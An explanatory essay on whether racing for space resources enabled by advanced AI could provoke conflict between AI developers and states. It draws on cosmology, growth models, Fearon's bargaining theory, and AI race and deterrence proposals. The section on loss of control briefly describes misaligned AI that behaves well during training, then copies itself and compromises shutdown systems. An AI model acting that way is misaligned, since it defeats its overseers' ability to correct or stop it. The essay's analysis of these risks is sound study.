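# Competition for the long-run future and for resources in space as a cause of conflict between AI developers and states

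## What is the prize, and what would let anyone claim it?

Nearly all the matter and energy that people could ever use lies beyond Earth, where nobody can yet reach it. Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) think this could change within the lifetime of people now alive. Advanced AI might let the leading company or country build industry across the solar system and then settle other stars. These researchers fear that once AI developers and states expect this, they will race for the resources or go to war over them. Much of the research on this risk concerns machines that do not exist, and it draws on cosmology, economics and the study of war.

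### How much there is

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The nearest large part of it is the Sun, which radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth catches almost none of that. By the time sunlight arrives here it has spread over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun (d, about 150 million kilometres), and Earth blocks only a disc with its own radius (R, about 6,370 kilometres). Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

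πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts humanity's present power supply at 12 trillion watts. The sunlight that strikes Earth is roughly 14,000 times as much, and the Sun's whole output is some 30 trillion times as much.

The Sun is one of about 250 billion stars in the Milky Way, according to the figure used in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Beyond our galaxy, the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone could travel. The space between distant galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord calculates that it could eventually reach any galaxy that now lies within 16.5 billion light-years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies and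 between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, but less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can observe.

Other astronomers' figures are close to these. *A Map of the Universe* (2003) puts the number of stars that Earth's radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, as Ord does (redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light). Most galaxies in the long-exposure photographs known as the Hubble Deep Field already lie beyond this boundary.

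These numbers are upper limits. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a civilisation whose ships averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the maximum. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and nobody knows how to use either. The boundary also depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. If that model is wrong, the boundary may be elsewhere or may not exist.

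The resources in space would also last a very long time. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that Earth will probably become uninhabitable within about a billion years, while stars will be able to support life for at least tens of thousands of times longer.

### From AI to other stars

The case that AI would open all this up is a chain of steps, and the evidence thins out along the way.

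The route to the prize begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) judged in August that current systems were not close to AGI. He also reported that AI had begun to produce original proofs of long-open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. AGI is therefore still a forecast, but it extends a fast, observable trend.

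Superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. People who expect it usually reason that AI able to do research would speed up research, including research on AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by humans. They argue that once the two are similar in size, a century's worth of technological progress would probably take less than ten years. They acknowledge that fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, would speed up less. All of this is inferred from growth rates that might not hold.

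The next step is an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast once robots and AI can build more robots and factories. Today's economies cannot grow that way because nobody can manufacture workers. To estimate how fast an economy could grow if somebody could, Binder took the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaced human labour with robots and computer chips, and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. In this model, output doubled about once a year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it instead of reinvesting it.

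Binder cautiously assumed no superintelligence and no new inventions, but his yearly doubling is generous because it applies to an economy in which machines already do every job. In his model of the transition from today's economy, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder had made the explosion look possible but said little about how probable it is. That objection seems fair. Robot production now doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* (2026). The supply of one part, the high-precision reducer, currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output.

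Growth at Binder's pace would soon reach Earth's limits. If energy use grew in proportion to output, it would equal all the sunlight that strikes the planet after about 14 doublings. Heat would become a problem before that. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth would warm it by tens of degrees. Another 31 doublings would bring energy use up to the Sun's entire output. Anyone who wanted to sustain this growth would have to move industry into space.

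80,000 Hours reports that the cost of launching a kilogram into space fell from roughly $50,000 on NASA's Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. But nobody has yet mined or manufactured anything on an industrial scale away from Earth. The structure that researchers in this field usually have in mind is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its output. Armstrong and Sandberg sketch one made from the planet Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would give 3.9 kilograms of material per square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Their machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, use the power to launch material into orbit, and turn that material into collectors. Those collectors would then power the launch of more material.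 Because each round provides the power for a larger one, the job would take decades on their assumptions.

The last link is the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. Armstrong and Sandberg point to natural examples such as the acorn, which does something similar with soil and sunlight, and assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything nature does and to automate any task. On that basis they find that a finished Dyson swarm could launch probes towards every galaxy within their range in six hours or less. This result depends heavily on their assumption that the self-copying payload weighs only 30 grams. With the 500-ton payload of a design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980, the same launches would take up the swarm's output for between 754 and 11,400 years. The probes would also have to survive millions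 of years in transit and then slow down.

Armstrong and Sandberg use a method they call exploratory engineering, which means checking that a machine breaks no known law of physics and that later engineers could plausibly build it. They admit that the first check is much easier. They expected AI and self-replicating machines to become available over the next few millennia. The idea that a Dyson swarm or a fleet of probes could arrive this century comes from the forecasts about AGI and automated industry, so it can be no more certain than those forecasts.

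### What a year's delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many lives could be supported by starlight that now goes unused. It considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and assumes it has 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each life lasts about a century, each century of delay in using this light loses 10³⁸ potential lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind, he repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans per star and still finds a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

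This looks like an argument for hurrying, and Bostrom drew the opposite lesson from it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of over ten million years in return for cutting existential risk by a single percentage point. (An existential risk is a danger that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.)

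Ord measured a different loss, the galaxies that move out of reach while a civilisation waits. The reachable sphere has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year each year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the yearly loss is 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in five billion. That is about three galaxies a year, a negligible share of the total.

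| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 0.00000002% |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

Wasted starlight may add little to the case for rushing. Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really." He points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can give up 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilisation that learned to exploit that would lose little by having failed to collect the starlight.

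Bostrom notes that people who care chiefly about those already alive have a reason for speed, because if progress is slow, today's population will die before the benefits come. But people who care mainly about the long-run future lose almost nothing by waiting, as long as nobody else is going into space to claim its resources.

If whoever reaches a star system first can keep it, almost all of the reason to hurry comes from competition. A country that waits a year loses one part in five billion to the expansion of the universe. If waiting also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that a rival takes everything, the expected loss from that risk is one part in a thousand, which is five million times as large.

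The case for racing holds only if early claims last. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such claims would last, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances to dislodge a settler, but they know of no standard treatment of the question. Humanity would still have the galaxies that a rival settled, so a government that expected the rival to use them well would have little reason to race. Racing could also make a catastrophe more likely. If rushing to save a year adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that ends the whole enterprise, the expected loss is fifty million times that of waiting the year.

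### War, monopoly and loss of control

There are three different fears about the prize: that people might fight over it, that one group might take it all, and that AI might take it from everyone.

One government's belief that another was about to pull permanently ahead could be enough to start a conflict, long before anyone reached another star or even built a factory in orbit. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this to the United States and China: if either clearly began to outgrow the other, the slower-growing country might use force while it still could, whether it was already behind or about to lose its lead.

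A country or company that seized resources beyond Earth first could dominate all the others without attacking them or even making them poorer than before. The same two researchers compare space to the land that Russia acquired between the mid-1500s and 1900, when it grew fifty-fold, partly through better military technology. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world is called a decisive strategic advantage. The biggest worry about such a lead is lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse. If the first wave of probes settled most of the places that anyone will ever settle, the values of whoever sent them might persist for billions of years. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously but calls the case for it very speculative.

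Both of those outcomes leave some human group in charge, but misaligned AI might not. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Engineers can find a weak system of this kind and switch it off. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a stronger one might behave well throughout its training, then copy itself and compromise the systems designed to shut it down. Loss of control is the outcome in which misaligned AI, rather than any human group, determines what happens. A developer that outran every human competitor and then lost control of its AI would not get the resources in space either.

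## Are AI developers and states competing for the far future today?

Companies and governments are competing to build more capable AI, and some have begun competing to run it in orbit. It is harder to tell whether any of them are doing so to control the cosmic endowment. A government might race because it fears a rival with better AI, and a company might race because it expects to make money. Either might also want influence over how the resources of space are eventually used. The motive matters because it determines what would end the race. A government that wanted only security could stop once it trusted its rivals to stop, and a company that wanted only profit would stop if it no longer expected to make any. A government or company that wanted control of the far future would keep racing even after it had achieved security and wealth.

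### What the founders of OpenAI said and wrote

In a 2019 interview, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that AGI might capture the light cone of all future value in the universe. The light cone is everything that light from Earth could still reach, which is roughly the cosmic endowment. Altman was explaining that OpenAI had limited its investors' returns because no single group of investors should have so much. Without that context, the remark sounds like a plan of conquest.

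When OpenAI set up its "capped-profit" company that year, it said that success would probably create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, and that the surplus would go to its nonprofit parent. Altman's remark is therefore good evidence that he thought the prize might be cosmic in size, but not that he meant to take it. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, but Altman still voices the worry behind it. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports his August 2026 warning that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI.

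In 2017, OpenAI's founders fought over the risk of one person controlling AGI while they were negotiating the creation of a for-profit company. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, wanted to be the company's chief executive and, by OpenAI's account, to own most of it. Co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

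OpenAI (2024) published this exchange while Musk was suing it, so it had a strong incentive to choose emails that made him look bad. The key passage is not in doubt, since ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the same words from the court case. But the released emails also include Musk's side. A week before the quarrel, he had written that he would control the company at first but that "this will change quickly". He expected a board of 12 to 16 people, on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

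These emails are about who would control AGI and contain almost nothing about space. The only link to space is OpenAI's recollection of a call in which Musk said he did not care about shares for their own sake and needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. A private remark is less likely than a public speech to be advertising. But if OpenAI remembers the remark correctly, it was also meant to persuade, because Musk was using it to justify his demand for a majority stake.

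Fear of rivals is much easier to find. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes Musk writing of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, "If they win, it will be really bad news". Sutskever and Brockman told him that they too feared a dictatorship under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's AI plans with the comment "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman agreed, and outlined a plan in which OpenAI would go from a nonprofit to a company and then, at some unknown date, to a government project. These men wanted to reach AGI early partly because they distrusted whoever else might get there, a security motive that companies can evidently have as well as states.

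### Musk and the power of the Sun

SpaceX, the rocket company that Musk runs, talks most openly about the far future. It acquired his AI company, xAI, on 2 February 2026. Four months later it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. In it, the company wrote that its mission was, among other things, to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars", and that a growing spacefaring civilisation would eventually reach "Kardashev Type II status". The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much power they use, and a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star. Humanity would need something like a complete Dyson swarm to do this.

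On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. In its public notice, the FCC (2026) quoted the company's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization".

It would be a very small step. SpaceX is also planning a chip-making venture called Terafab with Tesla and Intel that aims eventually to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year. A terawatt is about a twelfth of humanity's present power supply, by Ord's figure. At that steady rate, building enough hardware to use the Sun's whole output would take about 380 trillion years. If the installed total instead doubled every year from one terawatt, this would take about 48 years. The ambition makes sense only to somebody who expects an industrial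 explosion.

SpaceX's stated reason for leaving Earth is survival. One disaster can wipe out a species that lives on one planet, and the company wrote that it did not want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs. This motive concerns the far future but does not require anyone to control it, since two rival settlements on Mars would protect humanity at least as well as one.

The company also gave a commercial reason in the same FCC application, writing that the satellites would "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" (Fortune, February 2026).

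### Computers in orbit

The business case depends on electricity. Solar panels in the right orbit are in sunlight almost all the time, with no air or clouds to block it, and SpaceX estimates that they can produce more than five times as much energy per square metre as panels on the ground. AI data centres on Earth are competing for power. American electricity generation grew by less than 3% a year between 2023 and 2025, while China's grew about twice as fast.

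The FCC approved SpaceX's million satellites on 25 November 2026. SpaceX must start launching them by November 2033, reach 10% of the total by 2035 and half by November 2038 (Newsweek, *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, 2026). *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) gives November 2040 as the deadline for the full constellation, but Newsweek notes that the authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all of it. The Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society have raised concerns about collisions, pollution from satellites that burn up on re-entry, and interference with telescopes (*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026).

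SpaceX hopes to move much faster than the FCC requires and launch the first of these satellites as early as 2028. Its plans depend on Starship, a very large reusable rocket that had made 12 test flights by June 2026 but had not yet started delivering payloads to orbit. SpaceX warned investors that computing in orbit relied on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). American law requires companies to list such risks, and listing them gives some protection against lawsuits, so the warning does not show that SpaceX expects to fail.

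Others are trying the idea on a smaller scale. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to link solar-powered satellites that carry its own AI chips. It aimed to launch two prototypes by early 2027. In China, the company ADA Space launched the first 12 satellites of a planned 2,800-satellite computing constellation in May 2025. All of these projects can be explained without ambitions for the far future, because a company that cared only about the next decade's electricity bills could sensibly test any of them.

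### One company's hold on launch

Anyone who wants resources in space must first reach orbit, and SpaceX now launches most of what gets there. The company reports that it has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit in every year since 2023. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) puts SpaceX's share of commercial launches in 2025 at an estimated 82%. It also reports that the company's internet network, Starlink, had about 10,700 of the 16,200 working satellites in low Earth orbit in July 2026.

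Ordinary business explains how this happened. The Space Review's *The LEO toll road* describes SpaceX as its own biggest customer, with Starlink's income paying for Starship, which will carry the larger satellites that Starlink needs to grow. SpaceX's accounts fit that description, as the division that includes Starlink brought in $11.4 billion of the company's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025.

Governments also depend on SpaceX. It flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the US national security programme in 2025. The European Space Agency, short of its own rockets, booked SpaceX's Falcon 9 for its Euclid space telescope and its Hera asteroid mission. Musk controls SpaceX through a class of shares with ten votes each, so his motives matter more than they would if the company answered to many owners. These facts do not establish whether a lead in launch could grow into dominance of the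 solar system.

Companies and governments are already competing for a scarce resource in space, the radio frequencies and orbits that satellites use. The Space Review explains that, for networks in low orbit, the international system has traditionally favoured whoever files first, so companies and governments have applied for far more satellites than they could launch. Rwanda filed for 337,320 satellites on behalf of a startup. Phenomenal World argues that this kind of early occupation gives advantages that latecomers will struggle to reverse.

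This looks like a small version of the race that MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about, and nobody had to care about the far future to start it. But satellites in these networks last only about five years, so an operator has to keep launching replacements to hold its place, whereas a claim to a star system might need far less upkeep.

### What governments want

Officials in Washington often describe AI development as a race, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites several examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" When the FCC approved SpaceX's satellites, its chairman, Brendan Carr, announced that America was leading the world into "the era of super intelligence". Newsweek reported that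 Carr presented the decision as support for American "leadership and growth".

The goals in these statements are power and prosperity on Earth. None of the statements includes the far future as a goal or refers to other stars. This is a small sample, and governments do not publish all their aims. Still, a politician who wanted to justify an expensive race would have little reason to hide a grander purpose if it were popular, or to adopt one that voters found strange.

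Chinese aims seem, if anything, less far-reaching. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. China is competing in orbit, where the state-backed Guowang network is to have nearly 13,000 satellites and another network, Qianfan, more than 15,000. The Space Review attributes these programmes to economic development and strategic advantage, the same aims it finds behind Western ones. It also reports that American policymakers see satellite internet as a race against China and are speeding up licensing to win it. Each country can cite the other's satellites as a reason to launch more.

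A government could compete hard for the far future without knowing it. Some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. If so, a state that gained it while seeking only its own safety would also end up deciding who went into space.

### Would a different motive look any different?

Grand statements about the far future are not enough to show that a developer is competing for it, because they are easy to make and help to attract money and staff. SpaceX wrote about consciousness and the stars in a document meant to sell shares. Engineers may also work harder, or for less pay, if they believe they are helping to save the species. Musk may still be sincere, since he was talking about Mars long before there were public investors to impress.

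SpaceX's spending does not show whether it is competing for the far future. In 2025 it put $12.7 billion of capital investment into AI and $3.8 billion into its space division. It had no data centres in orbit, so the AI money went into computing on Earth. A company chasing today's AI market would spend this way, but so would one that wanted to claim other galaxies and believed AGI was the way to reach them.

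Musk's pay looks like better evidence. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he will receive one billion additional shares only if SpaceX's market value reaches $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony of at least a million people exists on Mars. It also reported that a further award depends on building giant data centres in space. Few boards would set such terms for a chief executive who cared only about profit. But Musk already owned about five billion shares, worth roughly $700 billion at the valuation expected before the sale, and he keeps those even if nobody reaches Mars. The award suggests that he wants people to settle other planets, though it is weak evidence that he wants to stop anyone else from doing so.

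Spending that made sense only as a bid for the cosmic endowment would be clearer evidence of a race for it. A company might fund self-replicating probes that could not repay the investment for centuries, or a state might prepare to defend asteroids that it had no means of mining. Current projects do not fit this description. Cheap launch and abundant power in orbit would help a company that wanted revenue or an army that wanted better communications as much as someone who wanted to control the galaxy.

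For the same reason, it is only mildly reassuring that few people openly want to control the galaxy. Companies and states could build most of what a race for it would require while pursuing ordinary aims, and their aims could change once the resources came within reach. Control of the equipment could also change hands. In a crisis, a government that had never considered expanding to other stars might seize the rockets and factories that a company had built to sell computing.

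## How could a prize in space cause a war on Earth?

Two governments that wanted the same resources in space would have a good reason not to fight over them. War kills people and destroys wealth, so however the fighting ended, both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) called it the central puzzle about war that wars happen despite these costs. He argued that an explanation of war between rational governments has to show why they failed to find a deal that both preferred to fighting. It is not enough to show that one of them hoped to gain from war, or that no higher authority could stop them.

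### Why bargaining fails

One reason is private information. A government knows things about its own strength and resolve that its opponent does not, and it can often get better terms by bluffing. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians thought the Japanese army was weak. Japan's leaders could not convince them otherwise, because Russia had no reason to believe their boasts, and revealing their plans could have made winning harder.

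Governments could easily misjudge each other's AI in the same way. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. It points out that satellites can reveal a rival's data centres but not the algorithms running in them, and that outsiders will know even less once developers keep their best models private for longer.

Bargaining can also fail because of a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting collapses because one side could later break it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to, and they cannot build trust over time because either would die the first time he trusted wrongly.

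Fearon's third reason is that some prizes may be impossible to divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He found this less convincing than the first two, since governments can usually compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even if two states want something indivisible, both would prefer a lottery that gave each the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction. They fight because they cannot trust the loser to respect the draw, which is again a commitment problem. Resources in space are easy to divide anyway, since rivals could share even the light of a single star.

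Powell worked out when the inability to make binding promises leads to war. Suppose that one state is about to become much stronger. To keep its rival from attacking first, it has to offer at least as much as the rival could win by fighting now. It can hand over everything it has today, and it can promise a share of the future. But nobody will believe a promise to accept less in future than it could then take by force. War follows when

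M₂ > 1 + δ(B − M₁)

Here M₂ is what the threatened state can secure by fighting now, and 1 is everything the two states can divide today. B is the value of everything they will divide from the next period onwards, and M₁ is what the rising state will be able to secure by fighting once it is stronger. Both states weight the next period by δ, a number between 0 and 1, relative to this one. A large and rapid gain in power raises M₁ so much that the rising state's best believable offer is too small to prevent war. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate the threatened state for each small shift as it happens.

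A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. In Fearon's words, the attacker "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. His example is the American-led war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on that oil.

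### A war in numbers

Suppose two countries want the resources of space, whose total value we set at 1. They are equally strong, so each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 0.2 from fighting it. One country, the leader, is about to build superintelligence. Once it does, the other country's chance of winning falls to 0.1.

| What happens | Value to the rival | Value to the leader |
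|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| War after the leader has superintelligence | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| The rival waits and the leader keeps everything | 0 | 1 |
| A binding agreement to divide the prize equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the rival waits, it gets whatever the leader chooses to give it. It cannot demand a share by threatening to fight, because by then fighting would leave it worse off than getting nothing. The rival therefore does better to attack now unless it trusts the leader to hand over at least 0.3 of the prize. If it attacks, each country ends up with 0.3 and the war destroys the remaining 0.4.

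Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. In this example, only the country falling behind has a reason to start a war, because the leader can get everything by waiting.

Any agreement that bound the leader to give its rival between 0.3 and 0.7 of the prize would prevent the war. The rival would rather fight than accept less than 0.3, and the leader would rather fight than give up more than 0.7. The leader would promise 0.4 to avoid an attack, and might intend to keep that promise. But once it had superintelligence, keeping the promise would mean giving up 0.4 of the prize, and nobody could force it to do that.

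For an ordinary prize, the leader could solve this by giving its rival a share in advance. If half of the prize were available today, the leader could hand over slightly more than 0.3 at once, and the rival would have no reason to attack. The leader cannot do this when the whole prize lies in the future, because even everything it owns on Earth would be worth almost nothing compared with the output of the Sun.

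*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make a believable promise not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. It argues that this would be very hard if the adversaries were confident that America would gain such an advantage and abuse it. It argues that there is more hope in a case it describes as more realistic, in which the adversaries fear this but are unsure.

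The example supports this view. Suppose the rival thinks the leader has only an even chance of building superintelligence, and expects to get half the prize if the leader fails. Waiting is then worth 0.25 plus half of whatever a dominant leader would give. The rival will wait if it expects a dominant leader to give it just 0.1, rather than the 0.3 it would need if the leader were certain to succeed, so reassurance does not have to be perfect to prevent a war.

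The LessWrong essay suggests two technologies that could help: lie detectors good enough to show that leaders intend to honour a treaty, and AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Neither exists in a reliable form.

### What a cosmic prize adds

Two countries could reason this way without considering space, because one that feared domination on Earth would have the same incentive to attack. How much the cosmic endowment adds to that fear depends on what their leaders want resources for.

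Some people have resource-linear values, on which twice the resources are always twice as good. Someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible, for instance, would value a second galaxy as much as the first. To such a person, the damage from a war looks smaller relative to the prize as the prize grows. If the prize in the example were a thousand times larger and the war did the same damage, each side's loss would fall from 0.2 of the prize to 0.0002.

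This would shrink the range of shares that both countries would accept from between 0.3 and 0.7 to between 0.4998 and 0.5002. Small errors in judging who would win could then cause a war. When war does damage worth 0.2 to each country, they can still find a deal even if each believes it has a 70% chance of winning. When the damage is worth 0.0002, no deal is possible if each believes it has a 51% chance.

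This reasoning only works if the war leaves the prize intact. A person with resource-linear values would lose everything in a war that permanently ended civilisation, so they have an unusually strong reason to avoid one. Even a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of that outcome would reduce their expected value by 0.01 of the prize, which is fifty times the 0.0002 lost to direct damage.

Resource-linear values do not make anyone refuse to share. A person who holds them values a guaranteed half of the universe exactly as much as a coin toss for all of it, so any loss from fighting, however small, is a reason to divide it. *The puzzle of war*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds "unreasonable" preferences to Fearon's causes of war. A ruler who could not bear a rival owning even one star might have such preferences, and no division would satisfy them.

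Other people and governments have satiable values, which they can nearly satisfy with a limited amount of resources. For example, a government might mainly want its citizens to be safe, healthy and rich. One per cent of the Sun's output would give it about 300 billion times as much power as all of humanity uses today, so it would have little reason to risk its cities for the other 99%.

A rival would also have some reason to trust a leader with satiable values that promised it a small share, because the leader would gain almost nothing by breaking the promise. The rival might still attack if it expected the leader to conquer or rule it, but it would have that motive even if there were nothing beyond Earth to own.

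If governments want what they now say they want, the resources in space probably add little to their motive for war, because a tiny fraction would satisfy them. Those resources could add much more if people who value each additional unit of resources as much as the last came to control a government or a leading AI developer.

Even a government with satiable values might fight over space if resources there would make their owner more powerful. Powell discusses disputes over things that affect who will win the next dispute, such as the Golan Heights in 1967 or Czechoslovakia at the time of the Munich crisis. A state that gives them up becomes weaker and faces new demands. The material for a Dyson swarm would also affect later disputes, since the swarm would supply the energy for its own growth. A government with no interest in other stars might therefore decide that it could not let a rival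 start building one.

### The Manhattan Trap

Superintelligence would probably come before industry in space, so a war over the prize might well start as a war over AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would make such a war more likely.

One argument starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, rather than from a prediction of what superintelligence will do. They assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. If so, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have reason to stop it before it was finished. Either state might gamble that attacking data centres and chip factories would lead only to a limited war, especially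 if it used cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to race without a serious risk of such a war, and think none of them is any good:

- The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race against it.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. This is unlikely, because a project of that size would be visible in its energy use, its construction sites and its supply chains.
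- The rival might believe that it could win. This requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying would not remove the danger. If the rival could steal the research, America would lose the lead it was racing for, and if the rival could not, it would have more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence of what governments would do, because a war game shows only what its players think plausible.

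Winning the race without a war might not be much better. The winner could lose control of its AI, or the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own country's democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. They therefore believe that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to reach a compatible conclusion, that agreeing to a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Whether it is depends on how large the winner's advantage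 would be and how uncertain the states are.

This optimism depends on the low score for racing alone, which makes sense if states want only security, as Katzke and Futerman assume. But a government that has resource-linear values and is confident that it could control its AI might give racing alone a score of 12, because it would get nearly the whole cosmic endowment. It would then do better by racing whatever its rival did, scoring 12 instead of 10 if the rival held back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival raced. If both governments thought this way, they would both race and end up with 1 each. Ambitions in space could therefore destroy an agreement that two governments would have kept if they wanted only security.

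### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect states to use force rather than let a rival gain total dominance. They recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that people take preventive war seriously when they fear a new weapon, but neither attack happened, which suggests that governments tend to hold back.

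*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes turning this fear into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state would know that if it tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or having insiders tamper with the model. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems. The most extreme steps would be missile strikes on data centres and then wider war.

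Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading AI powers are already roughly in this position, because large AI projects are so hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could strike during construction, and a buried computer would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

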